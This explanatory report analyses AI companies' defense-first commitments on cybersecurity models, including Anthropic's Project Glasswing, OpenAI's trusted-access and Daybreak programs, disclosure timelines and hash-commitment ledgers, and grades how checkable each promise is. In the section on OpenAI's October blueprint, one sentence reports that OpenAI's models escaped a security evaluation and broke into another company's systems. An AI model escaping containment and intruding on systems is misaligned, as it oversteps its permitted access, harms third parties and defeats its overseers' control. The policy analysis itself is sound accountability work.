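# Defense-first release commitments by AI companies and how outsiders could verify them

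## What is a defense-first release commitment, and what makes one checkable?

A defense-first release commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to give defenders access, tools or resources before or alongside the wider release of a more capable model. The defenders are mostly people who keep software and networks secure: security teams at technology companies, independent researchers, operators of hospitals and power grids, and volunteers who maintain free software. Such promises became prominent in 2026. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use. OpenAI runs programs that give vetted defenders access to stronger cybersecurity abilities. Both are examples of trusted access, in which a developer gives a restricted model, or one with lighter safeguards, only to people or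 organizations it has vetted. Under general release, any paying customer can use the model.

Whether an outsider can tell if a company has kept such a promise depends partly on its wording and partly on how software flaws become known, a process that is slow and mostly private.

### Why the order of access matters

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do things like read private data or take over a machine. Finding one takes much the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it, so a model that becomes good at finding vulnerabilities can help anyone with access do either. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, accepts this in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and calls the use of language models in cybersecurity inherently dual-use.

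After a capability jump, meaning a new model's marked rise in an ability of this kind, both sides get faster, but they do not have the same distance to run. An attacker has to find a flaw, build a working attack and strike. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a repair (a patch), test that the patch breaks nothing else, ship it, and then wait for the owners of what may be millions of machines to install it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a game-theoretic model of this race. In each round each side attempts one step, and its chance of success depends on the AI model in its hands. When the attacker uses a finished attack, the defender's loss for that round is

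d × (1 − c)

where d is the damage if nobody has the patch and c is the share of machines that have installed it. That share stays at zero until the patch ships and then grows by a fixed amount per round. If a tenth of all machines install the patch each round, half of them are still exposed five rounds after it ships. Shipping also opens a second route for the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw.

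Giving both sides the better AI model speeds up both and leaves the defender's extra steps in place. In Landolt and colleagues' analysis, this does not help the defender and can make things worse, whereas giving only the defender the new model for a period does help. I would not use their analysis to set the length of that period in weeks, because they took their estimates of AI ability from a panel of language models and let the defender see everything the attacker is doing, which no real defender can. The case for giving defenders access first depends less on those simplifications than any specific head start would. It also applies most clearly to finding and fixing flaws. For cyber conflict as a whole, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects of AI and concludes that no single answer covers them.

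The important measure is therefore defenders' head start, the time between their first access to a capability and its availability to everyone, whether from the same developer or another. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, about eight months behind the frontier based on past trends. The head start can therefore end even if a company keeps its own model restricted, because another developer may release one with the same capability.

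### One flaw, from discovery to publication

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has helped people who find software flaws work with the software's makers since the late 1980s. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the life of a reported flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, went through these phases in early 2026.

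Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found the flaw using Mythos Preview. It had been in the code for 17 years and allowed an attacker to take complete control of certain servers. The finder of a flaw normally reports it privately to the vendor, CERT/CC's word for whoever created or maintains the product. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the vendor is the maintainer, a person or group responsible for the code and its fixes. If the vendor does not answer, or if many vendors share the flaw, a coordinator can step in. The maintainer then checks that the flaw is real, decides how urgent it is, and writes and tests a patch. FreeBSD published its fix for the flaw Carlini found, along with a security advisory, on 26 March 2026. The flaw's CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, is CVE-2026-4747.

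A patch protects only people who have installed it. Security people call the delay between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap. Willis (2025), writing for Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, described an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap". For example, a company that makes a chip driver may have a fix ready before the phone makers who use the driver have added it to their own updates. Anthropic likewise counts a flaw as "patched upstream" once the software's maintainers have released a fix, whether or not people have installed it widely.

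Publication of a vulnerability's details should come last. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the vulnerability privately to the vendor and publishes the details only after a set period, called the disclosure window. Google Project Zero (2019) gives vendors 90 days. If a fix is available to users before then, the team publishes 30 days after the fix; otherwise it publishes at the deadline. The window gives the vendor time to fix the vulnerability, and the threat of publication pushes it to do so.

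Landolt and colleagues identify three conditions that coordinated vulnerability disclosure depends on: attackers do not already know the flaw, the vendor patches it before anyone else rediscovers it, and turning a released patch into an attack takes longer than installing it. Capable models make all three harder to meet. Disclosure deadlines are also getting shorter. For flaws reported on or after 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a default deadline of 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise, or the release of a patch if that comes sooner. The limit for earlier reports remains 90 days. Anthropic generally withholds full technical details for another 30 days after a patch.

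### Differential access

The idea that a developer should deliberately choose the order of access has roots in differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. He argued that since people can seldom stop a technology altogether, they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. A model that finds vulnerabilities is both dangerous and protective, so the developer can only vary who gets it first.

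Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term "differential access" for this in a 2025 report. They define it as a strategy to tilt the balance toward defense by shaping access to AI-powered cyber capabilities. The "differential" is the gap between attackers and defenders, so the strategy involves both keeping a model from attackers and getting defenders to use it.

The 2025 report describes three approaches for models of increasing risk. Under Promote Access, for weaker models, the developer makes the capability widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it. Manage Access uses tiers, identity checks and logging. An operating-system maker might get a nearly unrestricted model, a small security firm a partly restricted one, and everyone else the ordinary version. Under Deny by Default, for the most dangerous capabilities, only a few defenders get access, or the operator keeps the model to itself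 and runs security tests for defenders as a service.

To choose among these, a developer first rates the model's skill in each area of cybersecurity from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state). The highest rating counts, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is rated 5 overall. The developer then assesses defenders on maturity (how secure an organization already is and how well it could use the tool) and criticality (how much else depends on it). Apple and Microsoft score high on both. Many water utilities are critical but badly equipped, and would need help as well as access. Independent researchers are often well equipped but less critical. The report puts the first two groups ahead of the third.

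Restricting access has considerable limits, and the report concedes most of them. It does not stop an adversary who steals a model, builds one, or uses an open one slightly behind the frontier. If too few defenders get access, the rest face such an adversary unprepared. Security researchers have long valued openness and may resent tiered access, and favoring some firms over their competitors may raise antitrust questions. Nobody had yet worked out in much detail which AI-enabled attacks the scheme should guard against, and for some threats ordinary measures such as multi-factor login may help more. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds a limit specific to company-run schemes. Developers do not see the whole threat landscape, and federal agencies and critical infrastructure appear less involved in the current programs.

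### Five kinds of promise

Companies tend to announce several things at once as help for defenders. These are worth separating because they leave different kinds of evidence.

A promise of early access specifies who can use the model and from what date. The recipients know whether they got access, so they can confirm whether the developer kept its promise, if they are free to talk. A promise about release timing commits the developer to holding back general release until a set date or until some condition is met. The delay costs the developer sales, but without this promise, early access may give recipients a head start of only a few hours.

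Promises of money or credits (prepaid use of a model) are harder to check than their stated figures suggest, because the announcement gives only the amount offered, and credits protect nothing unless maintainers spend them. Promises of tools, such as a program that scans code or drafts patches, are easier to check if the developer publishes the tool, because anyone can try it. The fifth kind is a promise to report publicly what defenders found, what they fixed and when. Outsiders can see on the due date whether a report exists, and they need such reports to judge most of the other promises.

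### Six questions to put to a promise

A commitment is checkable when an outsider can tell from its text alone what would count as breaking it, and could notice if that happened. The text therefore needs to answer six questions: who is bound, what triggers the duty, what the company must deliver, by when, what evidence outsiders will see, and what happens after a breach.

An invented example of a vague defense-first commitment is "We are committed to making sure defenders benefit first when our models make significant advances in cybersecurity." A precise one, also invented, might read, "Within 14 days of any Company X model first scoring above 60 percent on Test T, X will give 40 organizations on a published list free use of it, and will offer it to nobody else for the next 90 days. X will publish both dates and a monthly count of the flaws those organizations report and fix. An outside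 auditor will check the figures. If X misses a deadline, it will pay $20 million into an independent fund for open-source security."

| Question | Vague sentence | Precise sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | "We" | Company X |
| What triggers the duty? | A "significant" advance, as the company judges it | A score above 60 percent on Test T |
| What must the company deliver? | A "benefit" | Free use of the model for 40 listed organizations |
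| By when? | "First", by any margin | Access within 14 days, then 90 days before anyone else |
| What evidence will outsiders see? | None | Two dates and monthly counts, with an auditor's check |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | A $20 million payment |

The company behind the first sentence could keep its word by giving one large customer access an hour early. The sentence's trigger also resembles real ones. The Frontier Model Forum found that several developers' danger thresholds depend on whether a model gives an attacker "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and conceded that developers must use their own judgment about what those words mean.

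The second sentence still has a loophole, because Company X runs Test T and can keep the time limit from starting by putting off the test. A better draft would require X to test every model within a week of its first internal use, though outsiders would then need a way to learn that date.

A promise can pass this test and still not be a good one. The 40 organizations might be X's best customers, and a hospital with access is no safer if it has nobody to use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that before claiming that restriction gains time, a reviewer should name the groups it affects, the substitutes each of them already has, and the protection that defenders can deploy on a stated schedule. Observers can then test the claim against what happened.

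### Why outsiders start blind

Even when a promise is well drafted, the company still has most of the facts. Only the company knows when a capability first appeared internally, and at the start only it knows fully who has access and what they have found.

The FreeBSD flaw illustrates the first of these. According to the timeline in flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a hostile blog post, Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026. The company described the model publicly on 7 April, 42 days later. Between those dates, FreeBSD's advisory credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" without naming the model. A participant in the forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude* pointed out that readers know which model it was only because of the April write-up. Someone following the public record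 in March would have seen a serious bug fixed but had no reason to suspect a jump in capability.

Aspen Digital published a paper by four Comcast employees who complain that developers alone decide who gets access, and that excluded organizations "are left to guess" whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. Comcast has a stake in this because it runs communications networks, but the complaint is fair. They call for public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do in return, how access widens, who coordinates it and who sets the terms. Organizations that do get access may not be free to discuss it. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* recounts that confidentiality agreements at first bound the Glasswing partners. Anthropic says the partners requested the agreements, and it told the Wall Street Journal that it had since adapted them so that key information could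 spread.

Companies have the best reason for secrecy when they withhold the flaws their models find. When Anthropic presented Mythos Preview, maintainers had not yet patched over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found, and publishing the details would have helped attackers exploit them. But the same secrecy would also hide that a company had found very little. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic listed 37,966 candidate flaws found by its models, of which it had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629. For a flaw not yet reported, outsiders see a date and a hash commitment, a short digital fingerprint of a document that lets them check the document later. Once Anthropic reports the flaw, they also see its status and severity ratings, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the name of the affected project stays hidden until the disclosure window closes.

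Some of that could be published sooner. Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has announced, within about a week of each report, which vendor received it, which product it concerns, and when the 90 days run out. For example, an entry in its *Reporting Transparency* records a report to Apple about macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Willis expected the objection that this helps attackers, and answered that the team withholds every technical detail that would materially help anyone find the flaw. The team handles a small number of flaws, mostly in large vendors' products. It is less clear whether the same notice would be safe for a volunteer maintainer with dozens of open reports.

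## What exactly have AI companies and governments promised?

Anthropic and OpenAI have made their promises to defenders in more than a dozen announcements, plans and help pages, the earliest from December 2025. Most of these mix past actions, promises and hopes, and often only the verb distinguishes them. For example, "we've donated" describes a past action, "we will report" is a promise, and "we intend to expand" does not commit the company to act.

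### The launch of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, names eleven outside partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three make devices or chips (Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA), and three sell networking or security products (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for "several weeks", so Anthropic had largely kept its promise of early access before making it public. Anthropic gave no start date, so nobody can calculate the partners' head start from the announcement.

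Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the whole industry, and its partners were to share information with each other "to the extent they're able". At first, the partners' confidentiality agreements allowed little of this sharing. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic relaxed the terms in May to let partners pass findings to regulators, maintainers or the public at their own discretion, as long as they followed responsible disclosure.

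In its most precise clause, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days of the launch, by 6 July 2026, on what it had learned and on the "vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made that can be disclosed". Most of the other clauses give outsiders no such date to check. The clause is much looser about what the report must contain. Anthropic decides what "can be disclosed" and set no minimum, so either a page of general lessons or a detailed list of repairs would satisfy the wording. It published an interim update on 22 May.

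Other parts of the launch text are weaker still. Anthropic said it would work with security organizations on recommendations for changing security practice. It gave no date, and said the recommendations would "potentially" cover seven topics, from disclosure to automated patching. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, but did not offer to set one up. In the May update, Anthropic made a firmer but easily overlooked commitment to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. Outsiders cannot check this because they have no list of those packages.

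### When everyone else gets the model

Anthropic's wording about when the head start would end changed over two months. In April it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class models" safely at scale, once it had made progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In May the condition became "far stronger safeguards". On 2 June, in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it became "highly robust safeguards", which the company said neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

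One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. The company later wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Fable 5 made the model broadly available while blocking dual-use cyber work. The safeguards were deliberately cautious at launch, and Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that they might also block some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

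The release did not break Anthropic's promise as written. Anthropic had ruled out general release only for Mythos Preview, and for later models of that class it had set a condition that it alone could judge. But many readers had understood the promise to be firmer. CyberScoop, covering the June expansion, reported that Anthropic had said it would not release Mythos-class models to the general public, and gave the missing safeguards as the reason. Anyone who relied on that summary would have been surprised within days. If Anthropic had named a test for the safeguards and a score they had to reach, outsiders could have seen whether it had finished the work that week or changed the standard.

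The Fable 5 release also makes the head start harder to define. It came 63 days after the Glasswing launch. If Fable 5's safeguards hold, though, the public still lacks the abilities that mattered, and defenders with unrestricted access stay ahead. If users can get round the safeguards, the head start ended on 9 June. So a promise to hold back a *capability* takes more checking than a promise to hold back a *model*: the release date is public, and the strength of the safeguards is not. (The first general release was also brief. Within days, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Anthropic paused Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a White House directive.)

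OpenAI never promised such a delay for its general models. A week after the Glasswing launch, it wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that its existing safeguards were good enough for broad deployment of its current models, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to suffice for more powerful ones. It reserved tighter limits for models it had specifically trained to be more permissive in security work.

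### From a partner list to an application form

In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. They included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which were poorly represented in the first group. Anthropic estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the partners, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. So none of them got access on the day of the announcement, and an organization that never met the requirements would still count among the 150.

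Axios put the total after the expansion at more than 200 companies and governments. Other organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to be let in. The company was working on a formal program to decide who would get its less restricted models, but had no timeline for it. In August it promised to expand its existing Cyber Verification Program "in the coming weeks", and it did so on 6 October, a little over six weeks later.

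The new program replaced invitation with application. Glasswing members moved into the highest of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out in detail:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users per organization | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
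| Red Team Access | Authorized simulated attacks and building the tools for them | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

A testing firm can qualify for the middle tier with, for example, a recent CVE credit in its own name. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, public information about its services, and a redacted report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government. The Comcast employees complained that excluded organizations had to guess at the reasons, and these rules address part of that complaint. Applicants can now compare themselves with published criteria, but meeting them does not guarantee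 approval, and outsiders still cannot see who applied or whom Anthropic turned down.

The October note goes further than the April launch because it also makes a promise about future models. Each tier includes Anthropic's most capable models "and new models moving forward". However, Anthropic did not promise that approved defenders would get new models before other customers. It could release a new model to both groups at the same time and still keep its promise, since the defenders would have lighter safeguards.

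### OpenAI's route: lighter safeguards for known users

OpenAI began earlier and aimed for larger numbers. In December 2025, its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that the company's models had improved their score on a set of hacking exercises from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. It also promised a trusted access program "soon", free scanning for selected open-source projects, and an advisory council of security practitioners. The trusted access program followed eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026. By April, OpenAI said its free scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects.

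OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from the code's owner or from an attacker, so safeguards that block attackers also hinder owners. Under the Trusted Access program, people who verify their identity face fewer of these restrictions. OpenAI described the aim as getting its most capable models and tools "in the hands of defenders first", but it set no period in which only defenders would have them, so "first" here means priority rather than earlier access.

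The April post added higher tiers and a model for them, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work and can examine finished programs without their source code. OpenAI started with vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, and planned to extend the wider program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also promised to scale defense "in lockstep" with model capabilities. Checking that would require a measure of capability, a measure of defense and a rule connecting the two, and the post includes none of them. OpenAI has something close to a trigger in its internal risk framework, under which it rates a model "High" if the model can build working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist complex and stealthy intrusions. It gave GPT-5.4 that rating, but the posts do not commit OpenAI to delivering anything in particular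 to defenders, or by any deadline, when a model is rated "High".

Later the same month OpenAI published an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which objected to limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners". Readers will have connected this with Glasswing, although OpenAI did not name Anthropic. OpenAI argued that attackers will not wait and that existing models already help them, so the best way to reduce risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries adapt. Anthropic shares some of this view. In June it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the most advanced tools. The two companies disagree about how widely to share the models until then. Approving only a few partners leaves most defenders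 without the model, but approving many requires the developer to catch every attacker who poses as a legitimate applicant. Neither company has published the figures, such as how often its vetting fails, that would help decide which mistake does more harm.

The plan contains few promises that anyone could check. OpenAI planned to expand access "in the coming days" for government defenders and for companies that protect many others, starting with finance. It intended to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through intermediaries such as security vendors, because many of them cannot run these models themselves, but it set no target number of hospitals and no date. OpenAI did name the first participating organizations that month, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

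*OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced Daybreak in May and later divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's ordinary models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations its specialized security models. In August, OpenAI expanded a partner program that builds these models into security companies' products (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). By September, OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, about ten times Glasswing's membership in June, though the count combines access to quite different models.

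OpenAI has narrowed its long-list approach for its newest and strongest security model, starting with limited access much as Anthropic did in April. On 5 November, it announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities, develop fixes and stay within the limits that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would have it initially, because of concern about how it could be misused.

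### What the sums cover

The Glasswing launch came with two sums that reporters often mention together: $4 million in cash donations and up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic had already donated the $4 million, giving $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security efforts, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The recipients can confirm that the money arrived. The $100 million is a ceiling, and Anthropic provides it as computing, whose cost outsiders do not know. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. If the credits count at those prices, $100 million buys 800 billion output tokens. Split evenly among the roughly 50 initial organizations, it comes to about $2 million each. Anthropic added 150 more organizations in June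 but announced no further credits, which lowers the average to about $500,000.

In August, Anthropic added a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, again in credits, for organizations that help open-source maintainers. The grants go toward patching live vulnerabilities, automating scans and repairs in ways other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. The company planned to start with a few large pilot grants and share details of the first recipients "in the coming weeks". A separate $15 million program gives state, local, tribal and territorial governments credits for models that, as StateScoop noted, are publicly available. The credits may do a lot of good in a county office with no security budget, but they give it no head start because attackers can buy access to the same models.

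The first amount OpenAI announced was $10 million in credits, in February, for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The April post lists a "$10M Cybersecurity Grant Program" among the company's achievements. This appears to be the same money, so adding the two figures together would count it twice. OpenAI's Daybreak page also lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security, alongside a project with the security firm Trail of Bits that had 41 codebases under review.

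The pledge of 3 September is much larger than any of these. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion for under-resourced defenders of essential services, starting in the United States. Priority goes to water systems, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI described the $1 billion in two ways. In one place it covers subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships; in another, it is "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access" alone. OpenAI also did not explain how it values a subsidy. If a customer gets 10% off, OpenAI could count either the discount or the whole bill toward the pledge.

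The deadline is better than usual. OpenAI is "targeting" consumption of the full amount within six months, by early March 2027. A target for use is more demanding than a target for offers, since credits that a water utility never spends would not count. The target is also ambitious, at about $167 million a month for organizations that OpenAI itself describes as short of staff and expertise. By comparison, after earlier attacks on American water systems, the company had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help. OpenAI has not committed to publishing how much the recipients have used. Unless it does so anyway, outsiders will not know in March whether it met the target.

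### Appeals to everybody

On 27 August 2026, a week before the billion-dollar pledge, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI later said that more than 150 organizations had joined. The letter warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months, and lists tasks for four groups: all organizations, security and technology companies, governments, and frontier AI companies. It says frontier AI companies should provide "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", especially to critical infrastructure operators with small budgets.

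The letter fails on all six questions. It addresses types of organization and binds no signatory by name. The only trigger for a duty is a general sense that time is short. The signatories set no amount of access or money, no date, no public report and no consequence for inaction. They came closest on evidence, proposing that security companies measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how fast they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Those measures are better than dollars of credit, but nobody committed to publishing them.

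The letter is an appeal, which can be useful without binding anyone, and OpenAI followed it with a sum and a target date. But it is misleading to cite a company's signature later as a commitment. Google, for example, supported the letter, is a Glasswing launch partner, and runs one of the cloud services where participants could use Mythos Preview. None of this obliges Google to give defenders early access to its own models.

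OpenAI's October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, also mainly asks others to act. OpenAI wrote it after its own models had escaped a security evaluation and broken into another company's systems. The blueprint urges governments to invest in modernizing defenses and to require developers, hosting services and users to secure what they control. OpenAI itself committed to supporting calls for action and developing policy proposals.

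All of these promises concern software. Anthropic wrote in June that other abilities would in time help both attackers and defenders too, and OpenAI planned for its advisory council to eventually move beyond cybersecurity. Neither company added an equivalent promise for biological defense, such as giving vaccine developers early access to a model that is markedly better at biology.

### The executive order of 2 June

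Governments could supply what the companies leave out, such as a common trigger or a fixed period. The US administration made a modest attempt on 2 June 2026, when it signed an executive order on AI security hours after Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion. CyberScoop called the order "scaled-back". It provides for classified benchmarks (tests whose details the government keeps secret) and for developers to voluntarily give early access to new models for up to 30 days.

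The main cut was to the length of that period. An earlier draft set it at 90 days, and companies reportedly wanted 14. The final order set it at "up to" 30 days, much closer to the companies' figure. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered five would still be within the order's terms.

Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how the time is used. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. If defenders spent the whole period on repairs, the average patch for a flaw found on the first day would be ready at about the end of a 14-day period. A 30-day period would leave about two weeks for people to install it, and a 90-day period would leave about eleven weeks. Flaws found later would leave less time. These rough figures assume that early access leads to repairs, and testing by officials would not fix flaws by itself.

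The order has other weaknesses as a promise that outsiders could check. Access is voluntary, so a company that declines to give it does not violate the order. Keeping the benchmarks classified may be sensible, since a public test of attacking skill could teach attackers something and developers could train their models to do well on it. But it also prevents the public from knowing whether a given model should have triggered the process.

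### Which parts are usually missing

The table below grades the main promises. "One-off" means the duty began with the announcement and does not extend to later models. "Partly" means the answer in the text is incomplete.

| Promise | Who is bound? | Trigger | What is due? | By when? | Evidence for outsiders | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: access for Glasswing partners | Yes | One-off | Partly: 11 partners named, over 40 not | Yes: at launch | Partly: named partners could confirm | Nothing |
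| Anthropic, April: $100 million in credits | Yes | One-off | Partly: "up to" | No | No | Nothing |
| Anthropic, April: $4 million in donations | Yes | One-off | Yes | Yes: already given | Partly: recipients named | Nothing |
| Anthropic, April: public report | Yes | One-off | Partly: what "can be disclosed" | Yes: 6 July | Yes: the report | Nothing |
| Anthropic, April to June: no general release without strong safeguards | Yes | Partly: no test of "strong" | Partly: later models only | No | No | Nothing |
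| Anthropic, August: $35 million fund | Yes | One-off | Yes | No | Partly: first recipients | Nothing |
| Anthropic, October: three access tiers | Yes | Partly: "new models" | Yes | Partly: targets for two tiers | No | Nothing |
| OpenAI, February: $10 million in credits | Yes | One-off | Yes | No | No | Nothing |
| OpenAI, April: defense "in lockstep" with capability | Yes | Partly: no measure | No | No | No | Nothing |
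| OpenAI, September: $1 billion | Yes | One-off | Partly: two descriptions | Yes: six-month target | No | Nothing |
| OpenAI and others, August: open letter | No | No | No | No | No | Nothing |

Companies nearly always say that they are the ones making the commitment, and they usually say at least roughly what they will deliver, but they give dates less often. Four promises have a clear "yes" in the date column. Two of those describe things Anthropic had already done when it announced them, so the only real deadlines are the 90-day report and the six-month target. The report is also the only promise that outsiders could see for themselves had been kept.

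The trigger column matters most for the next capability jump. Seven of the eleven promises are one-off, and the three with a partial trigger depend on the company's own view of what counts as strong or more capable. None of the eleven sets a minimum number of days between defenders' access to a future model and its general release, although giving defenders that time is the purpose of early access. A company may have good reasons not to set a minimum in advance, since it cannot know how close its competitors are, or how dangerous a model will be until it has tested the model. It could still commit to announcing the number after testing, but neither company has made that commitment so far.

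None of the promises specifies a consequence for a developer that breaks it. The programs' penalties apply to the defenders. Under the Cyber Verification Program, a security firm that uses its access to serve customers without separate approval can lose its place, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. According to the program's help page, a firm that has waited two months for a decision due in two weeks need not reapply or contact support.

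## How can a company prove what it found without revealing it?

A company that has found thousands of unpatched flaws has to keep them secret, and outsiders have little reason to trust its count. Scientists once had a similar problem when they wanted credit for a discovery they were not ready to publish. In 1676 Robert Hooke printed his law of springs as "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he gave the solution, a Latin sentence meaning "as the extension, so the force". Anyone could check that the letters matched. But a patient reader might have worked out the sentence early, and if the law had turned out wrong, Hooke might have found another sentence with the same letters. A hash commitment serves the same purpose and almost entirely removes both weaknesses.

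### Fingerprints of documents

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short string, called its hash or fingerprint. The same document always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma in a long report gives a new fingerprint with no visible relation to the old one. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, a US government standard whose fingerprints are 512 bits long, or 128 characters. The fingerprint of "abc", for example, begins b751850b1a57.

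Nobody knows how to recover a document from its SHA-3-512 fingerprint, but an attacker can guess documents and hash each guess, so the secrecy depends on the document being hard to guess. If a company hashed only the word "yes" or "no", anyone could find the answer by hashing both words. The usual fix is to add a long random number to the document before hashing it. Anthropic does not list such a number among the contents of its records, but even someone who knew about a flaw would struggle to guess the exact wording of a technical write-up.

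Finding two documents with the same fingerprint is also practically impossible. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible documents than fingerprints, but finding one by trial takes about 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits. This prevents the company from preparing two records with the same fingerprint, one describing a trivial flaw and the other a grave one, and later revealing whichever suits it. The protection covers only the full fingerprint. The front page of Anthropic's dashboard shows the first 12 characters of each fingerprint, and an ordinary computer could find two documents that match in those 12 after roughly 20 million attempts, so a careful reader compares all 128 characters.

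Cryptographers trust these properties because years of attacks have failed, but AI may make attacks more successful. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes using Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to attack a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither is a hash function, and the attacks affected no system in use. Still, a company that wants its fingerprints to stay reliable for many years could publish a second one for each record, made with an unrelated hash function.

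### One record in the ledger

For each finding, Anthropic (2026) hashes a JSON document, which is text organized into labeled fields. The fields list the affected project, the exact version of the code, the flaw's location and type, and the times when Claude found it and when Anthropic created the record. They also include a description with technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw, severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm, and a separate fingerprint of the file that demonstrates the flaw. Anything unknown at the time is recorded as "null".

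People can lay out the same content in many ways, and one stray space would change the fingerprint. Anthropic therefore uses a canonical form, with the fields in sorted order, no spaces between elements and a fixed character encoding. Here is a made-up finding in a made-up kitchen timer program, cut down to five fields:

```
{"bug_class":"crash","description":"Setting the timer to 0 minutes closes the program.","id":"EX-1","project":"teapot-timer","severity":"low"}
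```

Suppose the fingerprint of that line begins 5e81c07d (an invented value, like the dates below). Under Anthropic's rules, the public would learn about the finding in three steps:

| Date | What happens | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | The company seals the record | 5e81c07d… and the commitment date |
| 10 March | The company sends its report to the maintainer | Also the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings |
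| 8 June | The 90-day disclosure window closes | Also "EX-1", "teapot-timer" and "crash", with a link to a card containing the full record |

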